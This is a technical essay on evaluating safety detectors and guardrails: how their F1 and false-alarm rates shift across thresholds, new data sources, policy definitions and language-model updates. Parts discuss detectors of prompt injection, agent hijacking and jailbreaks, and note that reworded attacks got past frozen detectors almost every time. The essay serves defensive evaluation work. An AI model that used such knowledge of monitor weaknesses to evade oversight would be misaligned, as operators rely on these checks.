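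The range of λ also matters. Each passage in these tests took 32 steps, so at λ = 32 the larger classifier would never run and the small one would decide every case. A small classifier of the same design scored 76.6 on ToxicChat, and the full monitor scored about 90. Macro-F1 therefore probably falls by more than 13 points between λ = 27 and λ = 32, just outside the reported range.

Macro-F1 also understates the variation in F1 on unsafe prompts because it averages in the F1 of the safe class, which makes up most of ToxicChat. The accuracy and macro-F1 of the transferred monitors imply an F1 on unsafe prompts of only about 0.53 for the simple network and 0.56 for attention. If the safe class's F1 hardly changes across the grid, F1 on unsafe prompts varies by nearly twice the reported 3.5 and 3.3 points.

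### Twenty random configurations

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) sampled combinations of training settings at random instead of testing a full grid. Their detector reads the log of an AI agent's tool calls and judges whether instructions hidden in a tool's output have hijacked the agent. A fixed encoder turns each step into numbers, and a small neural network reads the sequence. They listed values for five settings, including the learning rate and the network's depth, which allow 216 combinations. They drew 20 of these and trained a network from scratch with each.

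Across the 20 runs, F1 on 1,733 validation trajectories ranged from 0.983 to 0.993. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that their result does not depend on a lucky configuration, which is fair for the settings they varied. But they kept the alarm threshold at 0.5 in every run, so the experiment provides no evidence about sensitivity to detection settings. They could have tested other thresholds on the stored outputs without further training. They also describe the test-set errors as confident rather than marginal, so F1 might change little in a threshold sweep because few scores lie near 0.5.

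A range of one point matters here because F1 is close to its ceiling. The best configuration made 10 errors on the validation trajectories, while an F1 of 0.983 corresponds to about 26, a difference an operator would notice.

The validation scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the run's highest score across training rounds, selected and reported on the same trajectories. Pinjari and Saint-Germain evaluated the winning configuration once on 1,722 test trajectories from other tasks, and its F1 dropped from 0.993 to 0.983. That drop is about as large as the range across the 20 configurations. Selecting the highest validation scores and using harder test tasks could both have contributed.

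### What a random sample of settings can rule out

Twenty draws cannot show that every combination works, but they do limit how many can fail. If a share q of the combinations is below the floor, the chance that n independent random draws all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 14% and n at 20, that chance is just under 5%. A developer who sees 20 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of the sampled space fails. In general, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

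| Random combinations tested, all passing | Largest share that may still fail, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of 59 combinations fails, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%. The developer would need 93 draws with only one failure to bring it back to 5%.

The same formula applies when the floor is the lowest observed score. For DriftNet, up to 14% of the search space could have a validation F1 below 0.983. If the 20 draws contained no repeats, the limit is slightly lower, at 28 of the 216 combinations (about 13%).

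The number of settings does not appear in the formula, so 59 draws give the same guarantee for five settings as for fifty. A full grid grows so quickly with each added setting that the developer has to use very few values for each one. But the guarantee limits only the share of combinations that fail. The failing 5% could have an F1 just below the floor or close to zero, and could include the combinations that operators are most likely to choose.

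The limit also depends on how the developer drew the sample. If half the draws used k = 2, then k = 2 gets half the weight in the result. Draws must not depend on earlier results, so a log of tuning runs can't serve as the sample if the search concentrated on promising regions. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) rejects adaptive search for this reason when the aim is to assess robustness.

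The calculation assumes that each combination's F1 is known exactly, but a combination with a true F1 of 0.68 can pass a floor of 0.70 by luck on a small test set. More draws do not fix this if they are all scored on the same 60 transcripts.

### Why the lowest measured score is too low

Noise can also make a sweep look worse than it should, because the lowest of many scores tends to be too low. Suppose three settings with three values each give 27 combinations, all with the same true F1. If their errors were independent, the lowest score would on average be about two standard errors too low, or about 12 points on a fold of 60 transcripts.

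If the combinations share test items and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest F1 is only about 4 points too low. The highest is too high by the same amount, so the gap between them is about 8 points even for a detector whose settings make no difference.

This gap grows with the number of combinations. A one-at-a-time sweep of the same three settings has seven combinations, and under the same assumptions its gap would be about 5 points. Part of the extra variation in a joint sweep can therefore come from making more comparisons. The gap is largest when many combinations are nearly tied for last place. If one combination's true F1 is 30 points below the rest, it will usually have the lowest measured F1 as well, and that measurement will be close to correct on average.

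A developer can remove the downward bias by splitting the items in half. The developer runs the sweep on one half, finds the combination with the lowest F1, and measures only that combination on the other half. In the example with 27 equally good combinations, the second measurement would be right on average, because the combination's bad luck on the first half does not carry over.

The combination found this way may not be the true worst. If two combinations have true F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.64, noise in the first half will sometimes make the one at 0.64 look worse. The F1 measured on the second half therefore overestimates the worst-case F1 on average. The minimum of an ordinary sweep is too low on average, so the true value tends to lie between the two. Swapping the halves and repeating the procedure over many splits makes the estimate steadier, as long as transcripts from the same task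 stay in the same half. With only 15 unsafe transcripts, however, each half would have seven or eight, which is too few for the comparison to be very useful.

A developer who only needs to know whether every combination meets the floor doesn't have to find the worst one. They can calculate a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for each combination and accept the detector only if every bound is above the floor. This test doesn't need the usual correction for multiple comparisons, because a detector with a failing combination can be accepted only if that combination's bound is wrongly above the floor, which happens at most 5% of the time. When the sample is small, a good detector will often fail this test.

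### Dividing the variation among settings

Sobol indices help identify which settings lower F1, which the worst-case score alone does not show. They divide the variance of F1 across combinations among the settings and their interactions. Each setting has a first-order index, which measures its effect averaged over the other settings, and a total index, which adds every interaction that involves it.

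In the grid of nine scores, the average F1 is 0.674 for the lowered t, 0.825 for the tuned t and 0.776 for the raised t. The variance of these three averages is 39.7 squared points, and the variance of all nine scores is 142.5. The first-order index of t is the ratio of the two variances, 39.7/142.5, or 0.28. The same calculation with the column averages gives 0.17 for k.

To calculate the total index of t, the developer holds k fixed, finds the variance of F1 down each column, and averages the three results. The average is 119, so the total index is 119/142.5, or 0.83. The total index of k is 0.72. Neither setting explains much of the variance alone, and more than half comes from their interaction.

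An extreme case shows why the first-order index is not enough. Suppose two settings can each be low or high, and F1 is 0.90 when they match and 0.70 when they differ. Average F1 is 0.80 at either value of either setting, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total indices are 1, because changing either setting alone always moves F1 by 0.20.

Bell and colleagues' two main case studies show both patterns for training settings. In the first, they compared SGD and Adam, two standard methods for training an image classifier, and measured the difference in test accuracy while varying the learning rate and ε, a small constant in Adam. The learning rate had a first-order index of 0.990 and a total index of 0.996, while both indices for ε were close to zero. Interactions hardly mattered, so varying one setting at a time would have been enough to find the important one.

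In the other study, Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), the model and the dataset. The learning rate had a first-order index of 0.03 and a total index of 0.19, and the batch size had indices of 0.02 and 0.15. On two of the three datasets, accuracy held up if the learning rate and the batch size rose together, so varying either alone would miss most of its effect.

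The numerical evidence for that interaction is modest. The total indices have uncertainties of 0.11, and a comparison of models with and without the interaction favoured including it by less than two to one. The dataset accounted for 0.83 of the variance, probably because no model learned to classify images from the third dataset.

Sobol indices are shares of the variance in F1, so a total index of 0.9 means little if F1 barely varies. They can also hide a rare failure. If 999 combinations have an F1 of 0.85 and one has 0.30, the standard deviation is only 1.7 points, although the worst F1 is unacceptable. Measurement noise on a small fold can also look like an interaction, because it makes the F1 of individual combinations differ from what the average effect of each setting would predict.

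### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists developed a related method, multiverse analysis, to test whether a published result depends on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently. Bell and colleagues describe an early example, in which Steegen and colleagues re-examined a disputed claim about the menstrual cycle, relationship status and women's political preferences. The result changed depending on how the analysis defined "single".

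*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher lists the decisions in an analysis, finds defensible alternatives for each, removes implausible or invalid combinations, and runs the analysis with each one that remains, or with a random sample if there are too many. The paper also recommends reporting combinations that fail to run, which published papers usually leave out. For a detector, these might be settings at which training fails.

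A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with marks beneath each one to show which choices produced it. For the ten-step detector, the curve would rise from 0.516 through 0.653, 0.672 and 0.711, then jump to 0.833 and end at 0.887. The marks would show that one of the two lowest scores comes from making both settings lenient and the other from making both strict.

Linde and colleagues applied the method to a study of friendships in school classes, using 324 combinations of choices. The original study had supported the hypotheses that helpful children have more friends and that children who are similarly helpful tend to be friends with each other. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 5 combinations for the first effect and 277 for the second. The most influential choice was whether to measure similarity by the absolute or the squared difference between two children's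 scores.

Simson and colleagues ran a much larger multiverse analysis of a model that predicts from US census data whether people have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as which variables to exclude, which learning algorithm to use and where to set the cutoff, gave 61,440 combinations. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between racial groups in either the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate. F1 ranged from 0 to 0.598 and was similar for most combinations, but unfairness covered its entire possible range from 0 to 1. A sweep that recorded only F1 would have missed most of the variation in unfairness.

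The cutoff alone explained 8.1% of the variance in unfairness, and its interaction with the method of splitting the data into training and test sets explained another 31.3%. A cutoff that selected 10% of people gave the least fair results when the researchers balanced the split by insurance status, but the fairest results on average with the other ways of splitting. Testing cutoffs with only one kind of split would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others. These percentages apply to fairness in one case study, and the researchers do not claim that the same decisions will matter elsewhere.

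Simson and colleagues also checked whether a smaller sweep would have been enough. They repeated the variance calculation on random samples of 1% of the combinations, about 614 at a time. The importance of each decision and interaction correlated at 0.996 with the full-grid results, but the rankings of all the effects correlated at only 0.53, so the higher figure mostly reflects the few large effects. A small random sample was therefore enough to find the main sources of variation, but not to rank the minor ones. It would probably also miss a failure confined to a handful of combinations.

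### How far the grid determines the minimum

One objection to worst-case F1 is that the developer can make it almost any value by changing the grid. If the grid includes a threshold above every score, the detector flags nothing at that threshold and the worst-case F1 is zero. A very narrow grid can make the worst-case F1 higher by leaving out the settings where F1 is low. Adding combinations can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the worst-case F1 scores of two detectors are comparable only if their grids are comparable.

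The failing share has a similar weakness. It falls if the developer adds ten more values of t in a region where the detector works well, even though the detector is no better. Even a random sample depends on the lists it was drawn from. In the DriftNet experiment, the seven best configurations all used the highest learning rate on the list, so the results don't show how much higher it could go before training failed.

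Bell and colleagues expect this criticism and answer that choosing a range for each setting is more principled than choosing a single value. The range shows the researcher's assumptions, and others can challenge or extend it. That is a good argument for publishing the grid, but a developer could still try several grids and publish the most flattering one. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the options gives researchers another way to influence the result, and they consider it essential to register the important combinations in advance.

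Removing implausible combinations from the grid is legitimate if the reason does not depend on F1. For example, a rule that requires four flagged steps within a window of three can never raise an alarm. Removing a combination because its F1 was low would defeat the purpose of the sweep.

Developers can use resampled folds to find plausible combinations of t and k, as well as plausible ranges, by tuning the two together on each fold and testing the resulting pairs. In the invented example, a low t works well with a high k and a high t with a low k, so tuning would seldom choose the corner of the grid where F1 is 0.516. But if operators can adjust t and k separately, they can reach that corner, so the full grid is the appropriate test.

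Reporting the worst F1 at several grid widths makes the result depend less on one choice of grid. The developer could let every setting vary from its tuned value by up to 5% of its plausible range, report the worst F1, then repeat this for 10%, 20% and 50%. If the worst F1 declines slowly as the grid widens, the exact boundary matters little. If it falls by 20 points between two widths, the developer needs to find out whether anyone could plausibly choose the settings that caused the drop.

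## Tests of a fixed threshold on new data and new models

A sweep varies the settings on a fixed set of items, but in deployment the operator usually leaves t and k alone while users bring new requests and the maker of the underlying language model releases new versions. To imitate this in a transfer test, the developer freezes the threshold, then changes either the source of the items or the model that scores them.

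### Recoverable and unrecoverable loss

1. Choose the threshold on one source, either for the highest F1 or to meet a false-alarm limit.
2. Freeze it, together with every other setting.
3. Measure F1, recall and the false-alarm rate on labelled items from a new source, or on the same items scored by a new model.
4. Find the oracle threshold, the one that gives the highest F1 on the new items, and record that F1 as well.

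Nobody can know the oracle threshold in advance, but it splits the loss into two parts:

F1(old source) − F1(frozen) = [F1(old source) − F1(oracle)] + [F1(oracle) − F1(frozen)]

Retuning could recover the second bracket. No threshold could recover the first, which arises because the detector ranks the new items less well.

In the earlier example with two bell curves, the best threshold was 1.28 and gave an F1 of 0.74 at a 25% base rate. Three invented changes in the scores, with the base rate unchanged, have these effects:

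| Change on the new source | F1 at 1.28 | Oracle F1 | Recoverable loss | Unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 13 points | 0 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 19 points | 0 |
| Only unsafe scores fall by 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 7 points | 21 points |

When all scores shift by the same amount, AUROC stays at 92%, and shifting the threshold by that amount restores the original F1. When only the scores of unsafe examples fall, AUROC drops to 76%, and retuning the threshold recovers a quarter of the lost F1.

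The split is easiest to interpret when both sources have the same base rate, because a difference in base rate alone changes the best F1. Choosing the best threshold on a small sample also inflates the oracle F1.

The oracle is a poor reference when nearly all the new items are unsafe. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared text classifiers that need little compute with neural ones at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained one set of classifiers on four collections of prompts and tested it on five others, which together supplied 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, caught 26% of the attacks and had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.97 for a version trained and tested on random splits of all nine collections. Flagging every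 prompt would have given an F1 of 0.985, so the oracle would make the whole loss look recoverable even if the classifier's scores could not separate attacks from harmless prompts.

A neural classifier in the same comparison scored 0.981 on the five collections. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts.

A developer who works to a false-alarm limit can make a similar split without F1 by resetting the threshold to meet that limit on harmless items from the new source, then comparing recall with its old value at the same limit. Any fall in recall is a loss that retuning the threshold cannot recover.

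### One threshold, several models

Running one model at another model's threshold isolates the F1 loss that resetting the threshold would recover, because the test items and the model's ranking of them stay the same. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studied gates, which are models that decide at each pause in a conversation whether an assistant should offer a hint. The test set had 28,058 pauses, and 12% of them called for a hint.

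The threshold that held false alarms to 2% ranged from 0.205 to 0.725 across six candidate gates. In the worst case, a small model, Gemma-3-270M, lost 28.0 points of F1 when the researchers ran it at another gate's threshold. At its own threshold of 0.13, its F1 was 0.72. Four of the other gates had thresholds close to 0.6 and F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.81, so replacing one of them with Gemma-3-270M would lower F1 by 6 to 9 points even after retuning the threshold, and could lower it by several times as much without retuning.

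The gates' headline scores did not predict whether false alarms would rise or fall, or by how much. Good ranking does not imply good calibration either. The gate that ranked pauses best had the largest calibration error, about seven times that of the best-calibrated gate.

### Model updates under a frozen detector

An operator who keeps the same detector may still face this problem if the detector uses the internal activations of a language model that someone else updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 updates of public models. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the old model's activations and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold, both unchanged, to the new model's activations on the same prompts. They also tested two of the updates on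 a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total, and averaged each result over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test items.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. These five comparisons show the range:

| Update | Change in false-alarm rate | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
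|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct version | × 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base versions | × 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct version | × 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one later training step | × 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

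In the top row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's figure is slightly higher than the ratio of these two averages because it is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) In the bottom row, the detector became more permissive and missed more than half of the harmful prompts it would previously have caught.

F1 could have hidden the failure in the top row. With half of the test prompts harmful, the two pairs of rates imply that F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.81. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, F1 would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.09. A transfer test on balanced data could therefore show a higher F1 while an operator's false alarms increase fifteenfold.

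Resetting the threshold reversed most of the damage. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold to flag 1% of them, which required no new labels. In all nine comparisons where they did this, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For the Mistral update in the top row, recall at the restored limit was still lower than before the update, at 0.351 compared with 0.396, and on a second dataset at 0.626 compared with 0.713. In the other seven comparisons, recall stayed close to its old value or rose. On that second dataset, AUROC fell by only 0.004 even though recall fell by nearly nine points, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a 1% limit uses only the strictest ones.

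The updates mainly changed the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. Shire and Kim predicted in advance that adjusting the old scores for these two changes would reproduce most of the new false-alarm rates. Adjusting for both came within a factor of 1.5 of the new rate in 90% of 63 comparisons, which covered several layers of each model. Adjusting for the average alone did so in 73%. Adjusting for both was less accurate where the rate had changed appreciably, coming that close in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%).

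An operator can use the stored prompts to detect a problem as well as to repair it, by comparing how many cross the threshold before and after a model update. Across 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer, this check identified 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and raised a false warning in 11% of the others. A rule based on a large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, identified only 2% of those cases.

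Predicting which updates will cause trouble is harder. In the study's first phase, where most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, the false-alarm rate doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, which covered later releases and training steps, only three of nine comparisons showed a change that large in either direction. But the second phase also used a different prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Similarity between the old and new activations does not reliably predict trouble either. For the Llama update in the table, similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet false alarms tripled.

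### A change in harmless traffic

Only harmless items can cause false alarms, so a threshold can fail without any new kind of attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users. They tested five detectors on four language models. Four of the detectors read a model's internals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. One of the five, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts. Its false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. On WildChat, another such collection, the false-alarm rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

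The researchers set each threshold on only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Thresholds set on 200 ToxicChat prompts gave lower false-alarm rates on ToxicChat than those set on Dolly, so the small sample doesn't explain the failure. One likely cause for MTK is that its stored harmless examples included other Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts received unusually low scores and the resulting threshold was too low for other data.

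Resetting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But recall, averaged over twelve families of attacks, fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Recall fell because real users' harmless prompts score closer to the attacks than curated harmless prompts do, and no threshold can separate prompts whose scores overlap. After most of the model updates, by contrast, resetting the threshold preserved recall.

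Detection rates also varied widely between families, which the average does not show. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues call such cases operating-point failures, because the detector ranks the family well (its AUROC was 0.94) but scores it just below the threshold. They contrast these with ranking failures, such as a linear probe on Llama-3 whose AUROC on the same family was 0.59. An operator can fix the Llama-2 case if the false-alarm limit allows about two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts.

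HiddenDetect run on Mistral was the only combination of detector and model that kept its false positive rate within 5% on WildChat, where it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. This doesn't show that its threshold works well, because it caught only 3.7% of attacks.

Thresholds can also fail when users ask for a different mix of ordinary tasks. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail meant to catch email replies in which an AI agent passes on a malicious instruction. The guardrail flags a reply when its wording is too similar to the records the agent retrieved. Xiao raised the threshold until the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, then applied the same threshold to 192 new ones that used other request templates and record formats. It flagged 15 replies written by one language model and 69 written by another.

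Each set of replies came from only 24 request templates, so it contains less information than 192 independent replies would. Chance could explain some of the 15 alarms, but it could hardly explain the 69. The templates and the record formats changed together, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. In an earlier experiment, Xiao used the same templates for calibration and testing, and the calibrated threshold raised no alarms on the test replies.

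Changing the threshold would not have fixed this guardrail. On one model's replies, the guardrail at its default threshold of 0.5 caught 11 of the 19 that passed on an instruction and flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate ones. At the stricter threshold, it caught 1 of the 19. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote a record or reuse its text, so a high similarity score was the correct result for them. The AUROC between harmful and legitimate replies was 0.64.

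Xiao also found that the original code had estimated the guardrail's published rates by interpolating between points on a curve, rather than by applying the threshold. For one version of the guardrail, interpolation gave a false-alarm rate of 50.0%, while a direct count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold is therefore best measured by counting the alarms it raises.

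Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one collection. With those thresholds fixed, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across his test sources. On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, say, would catch hardly any of them. The threshold would have to be almost zero, and that would help only if the attacks still scored higher than harmless text in that range.

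### Flat on one source, steep on another

A sweep on the original data would not have predicted these failures. In the bell-curve example, F1 varies by only 1.4 points as the threshold moves from 1.0 to 1.5. If every detector score rises by 1 on a new source, F1 is lower at every threshold in that range and varies by 9 points, from 0.56 to 0.65. The F1 curve keeps its shape but shifts, so the range now lies on its slope instead of its peak.

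Majhi and colleagues observed this kind of change in a real detector. They combined LightGBM with a larger neural classifier, which they used whenever LightGBM's score was close to 0.5. Widening the margin around 0.5 from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by 0.001 on familiar data and by 0.002 on prompts disguised with misspellings and invisible characters. On the collections held out from training, the same change raised F1 by 0.095, from 0.478 to 0.573.

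The margin hardly mattered on familiar data because few prompts fell inside it. Even at a margin of 0.15, only 1.9% of familiar prompts went to the larger classifier, compared with 20.3% of prompts from the held-out collections. A developer who tested the margin only on familiar data would sensibly have chosen 0.05 to save computation, but would have lost most of the protection against unfamiliar attacks.

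Even with the wider margin, F1 stayed far below the 0.91 measured on familiar data. LightGBM scored 72% of the unfamiliar attacks below 0.35, so they never reached the larger classifier. LightGBM's features are mostly counts of words and word fragments, and the attacks used vocabulary missing from its training data.

Liu and colleagues' monitor also performed about the same across detection settings, but it lost about 15 points when trained on another dataset, even after retuning. The loss came from the monitor's scores, which don't change with the detection settings.

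### When the policy changes the labels

Sometimes the items and scores stay the same but the definition of unsafe changes. A platform for adults and a homework helper may need different decisions on the same message. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test collection for this situation, with 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs. Annotators placed each item in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A strict policy counts every tier above benign as unsafe, a moderate policy counts moderate and above, and a loose policy counts only high and extreme.

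FlexGuard, the detector in the paper, gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 20 for the strict policy, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one. Suppose that a detector scored severity perfectly. Half of the collection is benign and the other four tiers are of equal size, so F1 would be:

| Threshold | Strict policy | Moderate policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
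| 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

No row suits all three policies. Even a perfect detector loses 33 points at the wrong end of the range, all of which are recoverable. The middle threshold is the safest compromise, but the score still drops 14 to 20 points when the policy is strict or loose.

Real detectors also had losses that retuning did not remove. Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy on validation items, but the F1 of one existing detector, Qwen3Guard, was still 19.2% lower on prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one. They attribute such drops to training on a single fixed definition of unsafe, which does little to teach a detector to score extreme content higher than mildly objectionable content. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the share of unsafe items also falls,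 from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one. For a detector with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10% under both policies, that change alone would lower F1 from 0.87 to 0.79.

### Where thresholds held, and the limits of the tests

Thresholds sometimes transfer well. Talukder and Haque chose thresholds for 21 systems on a validation set of 26,410 pauses from one group of conversations, then applied them to a test set of pauses from another group. Compared with choosing the thresholds on the test set, this lowered F1 by 0.16 points on average and 0.41 at most, and no ranking changed. Both groups came from the same three collections and had similar base rates, and the validation set contained more than 3,000 positive cases.

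In Shire and Kim's study, 7 of the 18 comparisons kept the false-alarm rate within a factor of two. These included the last two training steps of each of two instruction-following models, where the rate changed by at most 22%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did. Thresholds set on WildChat also worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly's did, although neither transfer was exact. In all of these cases, the new source resembled the old one more closely than in the failures. Resemblance is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a threshold will transfer, but the Llama update tripled the false alarms even though the change looked small.

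A successful transfer test also shows only that the threshold works on the items tested. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate on its usual dataset rose by just 17%. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, the same threshold flagged 2.2 times as many prompts as before. An operator whose users often ask about medicines or historical violence would care more about the XSTest result.

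The test result may also depend on incidental details of how the developer built the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues repeatedly redrew the stored examples that MTK uses for comparison, keeping the test prompts the same and resetting the threshold each time. On one model, recall for one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws, and a single transfer test would have measured only one of those values.

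Testing on more sources helps, but passing twenty transfer tests doesn't bound the failure rate the way twenty random draws of settings do. The researchers chose from the datasets and updates that were available, and no one can draw at random from future ones. Attackers make the failure rate even harder to bound, because they can search for inputs on which a frozen threshold fails. When Biswas had attacks reworded to get past his frozen detectors, their miss rate rose to nearly 100%.

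When a threshold fails on a new source, a few new labels are often enough to find a usable replacement, as the experiments with Jev showed, but the operator first has to notice the failure. Rescoring stored harmless prompts will reveal a change in the model, but not a change in what users send, because the stored prompts stay the same. To detect a change in what users send, the operator needs a fresh sample of real traffic, with some of it checked by hand.

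## How much variation a deployment can tolerate

An update to Llama-3 raised a frozen probe's false-alarm rate from about 1% to about 3%. A company that checks alarms by hand might manage the extra work, while one whose alarms cut off paying customers might have to withdraw the detector. The importance of a fall in F1 during a sweep also depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms in that deployment, and there does not appear to be an accepted limit on how far F1 can fall before a detector no longer counts as robust.

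### What regulators ask for

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure and doesn't name F1 or any other metric. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

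Article 15 requires robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It does not mention sensitivity to detection settings, although a detector whose F1 fell sharply after a small adjustment would hardly be performing consistently. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, so many safety classifiers may fall outside it.

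An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The core requirements are unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Technical standards could eventually supply figures for tolerable variation. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies for specifications on accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. But the first standard to gain official status under the Act covers quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. The catalogue entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft.

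In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, so it would not bind developers even if it set a numerical limit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft about testing language models. A second draft, from August 2026, helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A universal tolerance for F1 would not fit well with that approach.

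The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more specific about evidence. Its non-binding draft on medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), calls for performance criteria fixed before the validation study, confidence intervals on every estimate, and results at different operating points, including for subgroups of patients. If users can change the operating point, the FDA wants the labelling to explain when a different one is appropriate and how to tell which one is in use. Its example metrics for the labelling include sensitivity, specificity and confusion matrix counts, but not F1. The manufacturer chooses the pass mark and has to justify it.

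This guidance may change. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper proposes stricter expectations for generative AI devices with more clinical significance or more autonomy. The paper sets no requirements, but such a standard would vary with how a device is used.

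### A fixed number of F1 points

A developer can still set their own limit, for example that F1 must not fall by more than 5 points anywhere in the sweep. Such a limit is easy to state in advance and check. It works reasonably well as an automatic warning when the same team tests successive versions of one detector on the same items, because a sudden drop is worth investigating whatever its cause.

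A fixed limit on how far F1 may drop is a weak condition for deployment, because the same drop can raise errors by very different proportions. The number of errors (false alarms and misses) per caught item is 2(1 − F1)/F1, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the errors, from 11 to 22 for every 100 unsafe items caught. A 5-point fall from 0.55 to 0.50 adds more errors but increases the total by only about 22%, from 164 to 200.

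A tolerance for changes in F1 also doesn't require F1 to be high. A detector that flags everything at every threshold would meet any tolerance, because its F1 never changes. F1 can also stay within the tolerance while the mix of false positives and misses shifts. In the ten-step detector, raising k from 3 to 4 increased F1 by a point but tripled the misses.

F1 doesn't even treat equal numbers of errors equally. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrites the shortfall from a perfect score as

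1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) / (unsafe items + flagged items).

The numerator is the number of errors, and the denominator grows with the number of items flagged. So if two detectors make the same number of errors, the one that flags more items gets the higher F1. On the invented fold of 60 transcripts, one miss and three false alarms give 0.875, while three misses and one false alarm give 0.857. Ferrer calls it odd to reward a detector for flagging more, and argues that if misses matter more than false alarms, the evaluator should explicitly give them more weight.

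### The price that F1 puts on a miss

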